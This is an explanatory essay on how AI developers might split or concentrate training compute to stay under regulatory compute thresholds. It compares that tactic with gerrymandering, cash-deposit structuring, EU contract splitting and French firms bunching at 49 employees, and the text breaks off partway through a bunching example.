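# Splitting and packing AI training runs to stay under compute thresholds: how far the comparison with gerrymandering goes

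## Training compute and the laws that set thresholds on it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used it to pick out the models that need the closest oversight. Once training passes a fixed number of operations, called a compute threshold, the developer must do things such as test for safety and report incidents. A developer near the threshold has a reason to stay under it, and might divide its training so that no single model or run passes it. This resembles gerrymandering, in which a party that controls an electoral map divides voters among districts so that its opponents win fewer seats than their votes would suggest. How far the comparison holds depends on what the compute number measures and what it applies to, such as a single run or a whole model.

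### How to count it

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. People often confuse this total with speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance in FLOP per second to the car's speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, confuses the two when it expands FLOPs as operations "per second".

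*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week would take roughly 53,000 of these chips running at that speed.

In practice developers estimate the total, and they have two ways of doing so. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, set out both. One starts from the design of the model:

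training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 comes from counting steps. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change in response takes about twice as many again, which adds four. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the sum is

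6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the same formula, which implies that they used a slightly higher token count. When they also count the extra computation needed to handle long texts, they get 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6 percent more. Some newer models are mixtures of experts, built from several subnetworks of which only some work on each token. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters.

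The other estimate starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak that a chip achieves. It typically falls between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Suppose that the cluster ran for 70 days, or about 6 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation:

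16,384 × 10^15 × (6.05 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The duration and utilisation here are assumptions picked from the usual range for large runs, so the close match with the first estimate proves little. Better evidence comes from 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to apply both methods. On average, the two results differed by a factor of about 1.4. That difference is small compared with a tenfold gap between thresholds, but it matters for a model near the EU's threshold, because one method could put the model below it, at 8 × 10^24, and the other above it, at 1.1 × 10^25. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

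### Pre-training, post-training and use

Developers spend compute on pre-training, post-training and inference. Pre-training is the large first run, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast and varied body of text. Post-training refines the model with methods that include fine-tuning on examples of particular tasks and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Inference is the everyday use of the model to answer prompts after release.

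For years, pre-training used nearly all training compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually used around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest general-purpose case they knew of. Post-training's share has since grown. Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, a shift they say they probably would not have predicted a year earlier. Post-training can also improve a model far more than the amount of compute it uses would suggest. Heim and Koessler cite research that equates some improvements made after pre-training with a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

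Using a model once takes very little compute compared with training it. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 3 × 10^23 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^11 FLOP for one inference, a trillion times less. With hundreds of millions of users, total inference compute can exceed training compute, but thresholds on training compute don't count it.

### Why regulators chose it

The link between compute and danger starts with scaling laws, which are regularities researchers have found in past training runs. When developers use more compute, with more data and parameters to match, the model's prediction error, called the loss, falls in a steady and fairly predictable way. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger runs reach lower loss. These regularities are not guaranteed to continue, and they predict average performance much better than success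 at any one task.

Other measures, such as direct tests of what a model can do, are closer to what regulators worry about. Heim and Koessler argue for compute because it can be estimated before training, when there is no model to test. A company about to use tens of thousands of chips plans the run in detail, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take. Duties can therefore begin early, such as a duty to protect the model from theft while it is still in training.

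Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model's design or data. Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip rental and 10^26 about $70 million. They call the rental price they assume rather optimistic, and they leave out staff and earlier experiments. A threshold in that range exempts universities and small firms, but it exempts fewer of them each year because the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

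Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to circumvent because, with a given design and training method, less compute yields a less capable model, so a developer who cuts compute to escape the rules also cuts the risk. This is persuasive for a developer who shrinks a run, but it does not settle the case of a developer who divides the same total compute among several pieces and then combines the results. How much capability survives the division varies by method.

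### How good a proxy it is

Even defenders of using compute as a proxy for risk call it crude. Heim and Koessler describe how compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. As loss falls, models get worse at some tasks, at least for a while, and other abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

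In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argues that the chain is too weak to base a law on. She points to small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters, and Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. These pairs are weaker evidence than they look, because parameters are only one factor in the compute formula, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. The smaller models are also newer than the larger ones, so the comparison mostly shows that techniques improve with time, which Heim and Koessler accept. Compute needs are still falling, though, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to rules of this kind.

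Hooker's point about inference is harder to answer. A model can do better by using more computation on each answer, and none of this counts towards a training threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises the same concern, that a model below the threshold might match models above it if it uses enough computation when answering. Counting this computation would not be a simple fix, because the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model.

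Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that the laws specify FLOP so loosely that developers can exploit the gaps. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and proposes replacing the fixed number with a threshold that moves with each year's models, combined with an index of several measures.

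Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter to select the few models that merit a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. This reading removes much of the disagreement, since the developer of a harmless model caught by the filter faces only some paperwork and an evaluation. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, because a model below the threshold may never get the evaluation that would have revealed the danger. Deliberate splitting would produce exactly this type of error. Lennart Heim also co-wrote the studies by Erben and colleagues and by Pistillo and colleagues, so the three published defences of compute are less independent than they may appear.

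### The thresholds today

The EU applies its AI Act using two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these rules began to apply in August 2025 and their enforcement began in August 2026.

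The United States has no federal compute threshold in force, but three states have adopted a threshold of 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the three laws together as effectively a national standard. The laws place their fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, called "large developers" below. Pistillo and colleagues describe two earlier American attempts that used the same number.

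| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Status, December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, indicative | In force and enforceable | Documentation, copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | In force and enforceable | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity |
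| California S.B. 53 | 10^26 | Signed September 2025 | Transparency and incident reports; published safety framework for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed December 2025, later amended | Similar to California's |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | 10^26 | Signed July 2026; framework and audit duties begin January 2028 | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | Notify the government, share safety test results, secure the model |
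| California S.B. 1047 | 10^26, and over $100 million in compute cost | Vetoed September 2024 | Would have required the ability to shut a model down fully |

Crossing the compute threshold now has substantial consequences in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Staying just below the threshold doesn't guarantee that a model avoids the EU's systemic-risk rules, because the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. By contrast, the state laws include 10^26 in their definition of a frontier model, so they don't cover models below it.

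The thresholds may also change. Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, arguing that the present figure covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026.

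Changing the thresholds would not solve a more basic problem. Every one of these laws compares its threshold with the compute behind a "model", and Erben and colleagues warn that this word is becoming harder to define, because developers fine-tune old models into new ones, build models out of parts of others and update them continually. They add that each legal definition gives developers a reason to prefer designs that satisfy its wording but escape its purpose. An electoral district has a boundary that some authority drew and published, whereas a developer organises its own training into runs and models, usually out of public view. This leaves open who decides what unit a threshold applies to.

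## How packing and cracking work in electoral districts

In most American legislative elections, each district elects one member, and the candidate with the most votes wins. A party's surplus votes in one district don't help its candidates in others. Whoever draws the map can therefore often change which party holds a majority by regrouping voters, even if no one changes their vote. Gerrymandering is named after Elbridge Gerry, the governor of Massachusetts who in 1812 signed a bill creating a state senate district that people thought looked like a salamander.

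### The same voters under two maps

Suppose a state has 50 voters, of whom 30 always vote Green and 20 always vote Orange. It has five districts of ten voters each, so six votes win a district.

If Green draws the map, it can put six Green and four Orange voters in every district. Green then wins all five seats with 60 percent of the vote. This is cracking, which means spreading a group's voters over many districts so that the group loses each one.

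If Orange draws the map, it can put nine Green voters and one Orange voter in each of two districts. That leaves 12 Green and 18 Orange voters for the other three districts, or four Green and six Orange in each. Orange wins those three seats and control of the legislature with 40 percent of the vote. Concentrating a group's voters in a few districts is called packing.

| Map (Green–Orange votes) | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 4 | District 5 | Seats (Green–Orange) |
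|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green cracks Orange | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 5–0 |
| Orange packs Green | 9–1 | 9–1 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 2–3 |

Real maps usually combine the two techniques, as Orange's does. Orange packs 18 Green voters into two districts and cracks the remaining 12 across the other three.

### Wasted votes and the efficiency gap

Cracking and packing both waste votes. Nicholas Stephanopoulos, a law professor, credits this insight to the political scientist Eric McGhee in Democracy Docket's *Expert Q&A*. A vote for a losing candidate is wasted, and so is a vote for a winner beyond the number needed to win, as Petry explains in *How the Efficiency Gap Works*. The efficiency gap, which Stephanopoulos and McGhee (2015), in *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap*, put forward as a measure for courts, compares the two parties' totals:

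efficiency gap = difference between the parties' wasted votes ÷ all votes cast

On Green's map, Orange wastes four votes in every district and Green wastes one, for totals of 20 and 5. The difference is 15 votes out of 50, a gap of 30 percent in Green's favour. On Orange's map, Green wastes four surplus votes in each packed district and four losing votes in each of the others, 20 in all. Orange wastes one vote per district, so the gap is 30 percent in Orange's favour.

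These sums treat five votes, half of each district, as the number needed to win, although a candidate strictly needs six. Using six would give 40 percent for Green's map and 32 percent for Orange's, but the extra vote makes no difference in a district with hundreds of thousands of voters.

When every district has the same turnout, there is a shortcut. A party's wasted votes equal all its votes minus half a district's votes for each seat it wins. Subtracting one party's total from the other's, and dividing by all votes, gives

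efficiency gap = (seat share − 50%) − 2 × (vote share − 50%).

That comes to 50 − 2 × 10 = 30 percent for Green on its own map and 10 − 2 × (−10) = 30 percent for Orange on its own map.

Under this formula, a party with 60 percent of the votes has a gap of zero when it wins 70 percent of the seats, rather than the 60 percent it would win under proportional representation. With five seats, no map reaches zero for Green, since three seats and four seats each leave a gap of 10 percent, in opposite directions. A lopsided legislature can also have a modest gap. For example, a party that wins 75 percent of the seats with 59 percent of the vote has a gap of only 7 percent. If courts struck down only maps above some fixed gap, a mapmaker could draw a map with a gap right at the limit.

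### Wisconsin, North Carolina and the Supreme Court

Wisconsin's Republican legislators redrew the State Assembly districts in 2011. Their mapmakers modelled how each proposed district would vote, and expected the final map to produce 59 Republican seats out of 99. In 2012 the party won 60.6 percent of the seats with 48.6 percent of the vote. The shortcut formula for the efficiency gap gives a gap of about 13 percent in the Republicans' favour.

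Democratic voters sued, and in 2016 a three-judge federal panel struck down the map, two to one. The panel asked whether legislators had meant to weaken some citizens' votes because of their party, whether the map had done so, and whether any legitimate aim could justify it. Its evidence included efficiency gaps of 13 percent in 2012 and 10 percent in 2014, both above the 7 percent at which the Republican advantage could be expected to last as long as the map.

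The Supreme Court heard the case as *Gill v. Whitford* and in 2018 sent it back without ruling on whether the map was lawful, because the voters had not shown that the map harmed them personally. William Whitford, the lead plaintiff, lived in a heavily Democratic district. Courts that look for an injured individual have difficulty with gerrymandering because the advantage comes from the whole map and each voter lives in only one district.

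A year later, in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, the Court held by five votes to four that claims of partisan gerrymandering are political questions that federal courts cannot decide. The case combined challenges to a Republican map in North Carolina and a Democratic map in Maryland. In 2016 North Carolina's Republicans had won 10 of 13 seats in the US House of Representatives with 53 percent of the vote, which gives a gap of about 20 percent under the shortcut. Justia's *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), a summary of the ruling, attributes the decision to a lack of "judicially discoverable and manageable standards" and adds that the Constitution assigns districting to state legislatures.

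The Supreme Court thought the difficulty was that a judge, to strike down a map, would have to decide how much partisan advantage is too much. The plaintiffs' claims rested on the instinct that a party's power should match its support, which the Constitution doesn't require. The majority also thought that fairness had no clear meaning here. It might, for example, mean undoing packing and cracking to create more competitive districts. The efficiency gap doesn't remove the Court's objection, because it measures how unevenly votes turn into seats, and a judge would still have to decide whether the legal limit should be 7 percent or 20.

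*Rucho* left state courts free to apply state law. Utah's courts threw out a map under a state law against gerrymandering. North Carolina's Supreme Court struck one down in 2022, then reversed itself and ruled that it could not decide partisan gerrymandering claims either.

### The redrawing of 2025 and 2026

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025 President Trump urged Texas Republicans to do it early, to protect the party's narrow House majority. Other states also drew new maps, though Ohio's constitution required one and a judge imposed Utah's. By June 2026, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Republicans win the redistricting fight, now its up to voters to decide* (2026), Republicans thought they could gain up to 16 seats from new maps in eight states, and Democrats hoped to gain up to six from California and Utah. About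 two in five Americans lived in a state with new districts.

In the same month, Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) estimated that Democrats had to beat Kamala Harris's margin in the 2024 presidential election by 4.9 points to win the House under the new maps, up from 3.1 points under the old ones.

Federal courts could still hear complaints about race, though no longer about partisan advantage. The Supreme Court then limited complaints about race as well. In December 2025 it let Texas use its new map, although a lower court had found that the map sorted voters by race. The majority faulted the lower court for not presuming that legislators had acted in good faith. In April 2026, the Court held in *Louisiana v. Callais* that the Voting Rights Act, the 1965 law against racial discrimination in voting, does not require states to draw districts in which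 a racial minority forms the majority. Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama adopted new maps within weeks. In September the Court let Missouri's old map stand for the 2026 election, reasoning that state law governed the dispute.

Virginia's voters approved a map that Democrats expected to give them as many as four more seats, but the state's supreme court voided it. The other new maps were used in the election of 3 November 2026.

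| State | Gain the map aimed at | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republicans +5 | Republicans won one targeted seat and lost two of their own |
| Florida | Republicans +4 | Targeted Democrats, including Jared Moskowitz, held on |
| Ohio | Republicans +2 | Both targeted Democrats won; three Republican incumbents lost |
| North Carolina | Republicans +1 | The targeted Democrat won; Republicans fell from 10 seats to 3 |
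| Alabama | Republicans +1 | The targeted Democrat won |
| Tennessee | Republicans +1 | Republicans won the targeted seat and lost another |
| Louisiana | Republicans +1 | Final round on 12 December |
| Missouri | Republicans +1 | Courts kept the old map, and voters rejected the new one |
| California | Democrats +5 | Democrats gained about five seats |
| Utah | Democrats +1 | Democrats gained the new Salt Lake City seat |

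### How thin margins backfire

Political scientists call a map a dummymander when the party that drew it loses seats because of it. A party runs this risk when it spreads its supporters thinly to win as many districts as possible. Under its cracked map, Green wins each of the five districts by six votes to four. If two Green voters in each district switch to Orange, Green loses all five.

Green could have drawn a safer map, with three districts of eight Green and two Orange voters, and two districts of three Green and seven Orange voters. Green would win only three seats in a normal year, but after the same switch it would still hold all three by six votes to four, with only 40 percent of the total vote.

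| Green's map | Green seats in a normal year | Green seats after two voters per district switch |
|---|---|---|
| Five districts at 6–4 | 5 | 0 |
| Three districts at 8–2, two at 3–7 | 3 | 3 |

The Associated Press article *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026) estimates that Trump would have won over 54 percent of the 2024 vote, a lead of about eight points or more, in all but one of the revamped districts. Justin Levitt, a law professor who tracks redistricting, told the AP that such a district is relatively safe in normal times, but that "some line-drawers got cocky". The swing in 2026 was large. Elections analyst Sean Trende calculated that the typical district in North Carolina moved about 17 points towards the Democrats.

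Redrawing can also weaken a party's own incumbents by giving them unfamiliar voters. Republican Monica De La Cruz lost in a redrawn south Texas district that had the same share of Trump voters as before, but about three in five of its voting-age residents were new to the district.

Much of the disagreement over whether the new maps backfired arises because some people compare the results with Republican hopes and others with the old maps. The maps fell well short of Republican hopes. Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, counts nine districts that the party had redrawn in its favour and that forecasters rated as toss-ups or better for the Democrats. Republicans lost all nine. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, finds that Democrats won at least 257 seats, their most since 2008, but that Republicans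 still won several more than they would have under the 2024 districts.

Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, compares the 2026 results with estimates of how Republicans would have done under the old maps. Trende calculated the change from Trump's 2024 margin to the Republican candidate's 2026 margin in each district, then applied the state's median change to the old districts. In Texas, Republicans lost two seats that they would probably have lost under the old map too, and the new map gained them one. In California, Republicans would also have lost heavily under the old map.

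Utah's old map cracked Salt Lake County, splitting its Democrats among all four districts. The judge's map packed many of them into one, which gave Democrats a seat but left the other three strongly Republican. Trende estimates that with the 2026 swing, Republicans could have lost three seats under the old map.

North Carolina is the best candidate for a dummymander. Wagner (2026), in *How a GOP redistricting 'dummymander' in North Carolina backfired by 2 seats*, calls it a classic example. Writing on 9 November, before the count was complete, Trende found that the old and new maps both produced ten Democrats and four Republicans. Democrats ended with 11 seats, so if the estimate for the old map still holds, the new map left Republicans with one fewer seat. That fits the New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), which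 found that only North Carolina's map seemed to have backfired, and "only barely".

These estimates can't establish what would have happened under the old lines, because some candidates, challengers and turnout would have been different. Trende also points out that the maps will be used in more than one election and may still help Republicans in a better year for the party.

North Carolina's result also shows a weakness in the efficiency gap. Democrats won 11 of 14 seats with about 58 percent of the two-party vote. By the shortcut, that is a gap of about 13 percent in favour of the party the map was meant to disadvantage. The efficiency gap measures how a map performed in one election, so a large swing in votes can reverse its sign even if the boundaries stay the same.

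### What gerrymandering needs

Three conditions make this kind of manipulation possible.

- Someone with a stake in the result controls the grouping. In Texas that was the legislature's majority. California had given the job to an independent commission, and Democrats needed a vote of the people to get around it in 2025.
- A cutoff applies to each group separately. A candidate who falls one vote short in a district gets nothing for the votes received there, and the party cannot carry them over to another district.
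- The result depends on the grouping. The 50 voters in the example produced either five Green seats or two, though nobody changed their vote. An election for governor lacks this feature, because the state counts all the votes together and redrawing districts leaves the total as it was.

### Packing and cracking applied to compute

In the comparison with AI training, operations correspond to voters, training runs or models to districts, the compute threshold to the number of votes that wins a district, and the developer to the mapmaker. A mapmaker wants its own side to pass the cutoff, whereas a developer avoiding regulation wants its models to stay under it.

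Cracking compute means dividing work that would exceed a threshold into parts that each stay below it. For example, a developer with 2 × 10^26 FLOP available, twice the threshold in the American state laws, could train four models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each and then combine them into one system, instead of training a single model.

Packing compute means concentrating it in one large model whose outputs improve other models that stay below the threshold. With the same budget, the developer might put 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP into the large model and 10^25 into each of four smaller ones, which learn partly from text that the large model generates. The large model exceeds the threshold, but each smaller model's own training uses only a tenth of the threshold amount.

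Both definitions assume that the law compares each part with the threshold separately. Whether it does depends on its aggregation rule, which specifies the runs, stages of training or companies to add together before making the comparison. If the rule adds the four cracked models together, their total is again 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so dividing the work does not avoid the threshold.

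## Splitting under older thresholds: cash reports, public contracts and firm size

American banks have applied an aggregation rule to cash since 1987. If a customer's cash deposits or withdrawals total more than $10,000 in a day, the bank must send the Treasury a currency transaction report, which police and tax investigators can search. Filing a report is not an accusation against the customer. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, explains that there is no general ban on handling large amounts of cash and that the bank must file whatever the reason for the transaction.

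The Treasury chose the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972, and some customers stayed under it by bringing in cash in smaller amounts. Several federal appeals courts held that this was not a crime, according to the US Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a guide for prosecutors. Congress made the practice, known as structuring, an offence in 1986, and a year later the Treasury told banks to add related transactions together.

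### Three deposits of $4,000

Suppose a customer pays in $12,000 in cash as three deposits of $4,000. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All of the bank's domestic branches count as one bank.

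| Where and when the customer deposits the cash | Must a bank report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, at three branches of one bank | Yes, if the bank knows the deposits are for one person | The day's total is $12,000 |
| Saturday, Sunday and Monday, at one bank | Yes, on the same condition | Weekend deposits count as Monday's |
| Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, at one bank | No | Each day's total is $4,000 |
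| Monday, at three unconnected banks | No | Each bank's total is $4,000 |

The last two rows trigger no report because a bank's total restarts each business day and excludes deposits at other banks. The offence of structuring covers both gaps. Section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids structuring a transaction with one or more financial institutions "for the purpose of evading" a report. *Appendix G*, guidance from the FFIEC, a council of federal bank regulators, quotes the fuller definition in the regulations, which covers cash in any amount, on one or more days, "in any manner". A customer who spreads the $12,000 over three days or three banks to avoid a report therefore commits a crime, even though no bank had to file one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

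Splitting cash deposits to avoid a report is illegal even when the money comes from an honest source. In one of FinCEN's examples, a man sells his truck for $15,000 in cash, deposits half in the morning and deposits the rest with a different employee of the same bank later that day, hoping to avoid the report. If the bank notices, it will add the deposits together and file the report anyway, but he has still broken the law.

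Whether the deposits are illegal then depends on why the customer divided the cash. A shopkeeper who takes in $4,000 a day and banks it daily makes the same deposits as the customer in the third row, and does nothing wrong. FFIEC warns bank staff not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on a Monday and another $9,900 on the Wednesday. In October 2025 regulators told banks that they need not report suspected structuring unless they have information that the customer designed the transactions to evade the rules, according to *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale.

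### Ratzlaf and the proof of intent

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino. He came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. Staff told him that they would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. They provided a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. When he learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought a cheque for less than $10,000 at each of several banks. A jury convicted him of structuring. The trial judge had told the jurors that, to convict, they had to find that Ratzlaf knew of the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but not that he knew dividing the cash was illegal.

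In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The criminal penalty then applied to a person "willfully violating" the statute, and the majority read those words to require proof that Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, argued that dividing cash is not always sinister. A business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to lower the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars or alert a former spouse. Ginsburg also cited an example the Court gave in 1873, when cheques of $20 or more carried a two-cent tax. Someone who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques avoided the tax, and the Court had called that a legal right.

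Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, thought the purpose of evading a report was wrongful enough by itself. Anyone who splits cash for that purpose already knows that the government regulates cash transactions, so they cannot complain that they had no warning.

The ruling upset many prosecutions, because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what suspects knew about the law. Eight months later Congress removed the word "willfully" from the test for structuring, and prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the reporting requirement. But Ginsburg's older examples still matter for other thresholds, because they suggest that American law lets people arrange their affairs to stay below a threshold unless the legislature has forbidden it.

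Collecting and adding up so many transactions is also a burden. Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress. Law enforcement agencies opened only about 5 percent of them through the main database. Some businesses found the aggregation rules unclear, and some agencies had little use for large combined reports about people with no connection to one another.

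Part of the trouble is that the Treasury has never adjusted the threshold for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. Members of Congress from both parties pressed for an increase in July 2026, as Roland (2026) reports in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, and one bill, the *STREAMLINE Act* (US Congress), would set the threshold at $30,000. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was working on higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Higher thresholds would reduce the paperwork, but customers could split $40,000 to stay under a $30,000 threshold as easily as they now split $12,000.

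### Public contracts in the EU

European procurement law relies much less on motive. Public bodies in the EU must advertise large contracts across the whole bloc and award them through set procedures. This duty starts at about €5.4 million for building works. Article 5 of the 2014 procurement directive forbids a public body to subdivide a purchase "with the effect of preventing it from falling within the scope" of the directive, unless objective reasons justify the division. Motive matters only in a neighbouring clause, which forbids choosing a method of estimating a contract's value with the intention of escaping the rules.

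Dividing a purchase is otherwise normal, and the directive encourages it because it lets smaller firms bid. Suppose a town is building an €8 million school and awards separate contracts of €4 million for the structure, €2.5 million for heating and wiring, and €1.5 million for the grounds. Each contract is below the €5.4 million threshold, but the town must count all three together, so the directive applies to each. The town could still award works contracts of less than €1 million each without the full procedures, provided they made up no more than a fifth of the total.

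Someone still has to decide whether several contracts belong to one project. In 2000, in a case against France about electricity and street-lighting works in the Vendée, the EU Court of Justice set out a test based on the economic and technical function of the finished works. The local electricity networks could be connected and all supplied power to consumers, so the Court treated them as a single work that the authorities had wrongly split. It accepted that the lighting contracts were separate, because street lights in one town do not depend on those in the next.

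### Projects split to avoid environmental assessment

EU law also requires governments to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before approving them. Whether a project needs an assessment often depends on its length or area, so a developer can try to avoid one by splitting the project. In 2004 the Court of Justice ruled against Spain over a 13-kilometre section of a railway of about 250 kilometres between Valencia and Tarragona. Spain argued that the directive required an assessment only for long-distance lines, and that such a short section was not one. The Court rejected this argument because it would let governments exempt any long-distance railway by approving it in short sections.

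In 2009 the Court faced the same problem with a power line between Austria and Italy. The directive required an assessment for high-voltage overhead lines longer than 15 kilometres, and only about seven kilometres of this one lay in Austria. The Court held that Austria had to carry out an assessment because the whole line exceeded the limit, even though the split resulted from the national border and not from an attempt to avoid the rules.

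The legal test in this area is whether projects, taken together, are likely to have significant effects on the environment, and it can apply even when they have different owners. Ireland had exempted peat extraction below a certain area, and by 1999 it had assessed no peat projects, although many small mechanised operations were steadily destroying its bogs. The Court ruled against Ireland for setting size thresholds without considering the cumulative effect of the projects below them. The government was at fault for its choice of threshold, and the peat cutters had done nothing to evade it.

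### French firms with 49 employees

A business near a threshold can also stay below it by remaining small. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In the 1990s and 2000s, a firm of that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these laws from data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007.

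In most economies the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. The French data have a bulge just below 50 employees, which economists call bunching, and a sharp drop at 50. More than twice as many firms have 49 employees as have 50.

Garicano and colleagues estimated the cost of the extra duties from the bulge, using a model in which more able managers run larger firms. Some managers who would otherwise employ slightly more than 50 people stop at 49. Those with much larger firms accept the duties but hire somewhat fewer people, because each employee costs more. The more firms stop at 49, and the further the number of firms falls above 50, the higher the cost must be. They estimated that it was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

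The loss to the whole economy is less certain because it depends on wages. The 2016 study estimated it at 3.4 percent of GDP if French wages adjusted only partly, and 1.3 percent if they adjusted fully. An earlier version, using data from 2002 to 2007, put it below 1 percent if wages were flexible and above 5 percent if they could not fall. In that version, Garicano and colleagues found that workers lost most and small firms gained in both cases. The bunching is direct evidence that firms respond to the threshold, but the GDP figures depend heavily on assumptions about the labour market.

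### How to measure bunching

Measuring bunching requires an estimate of how many firms of each size there would be without the threshold. Researchers usually fit a smooth curve to the numbers well above and well below it, then extend the curve across the part in between. They compare the curve with the actual count, as in this invented example:

| Employees | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
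| Firms expected from the curve | 106 | 103 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 91 |
| Firms observed | 116 | 133 | 170 | 37 | 54 | 81 |
| Difference | +10 | +30 | +70 | −60 | −40 | −10 |

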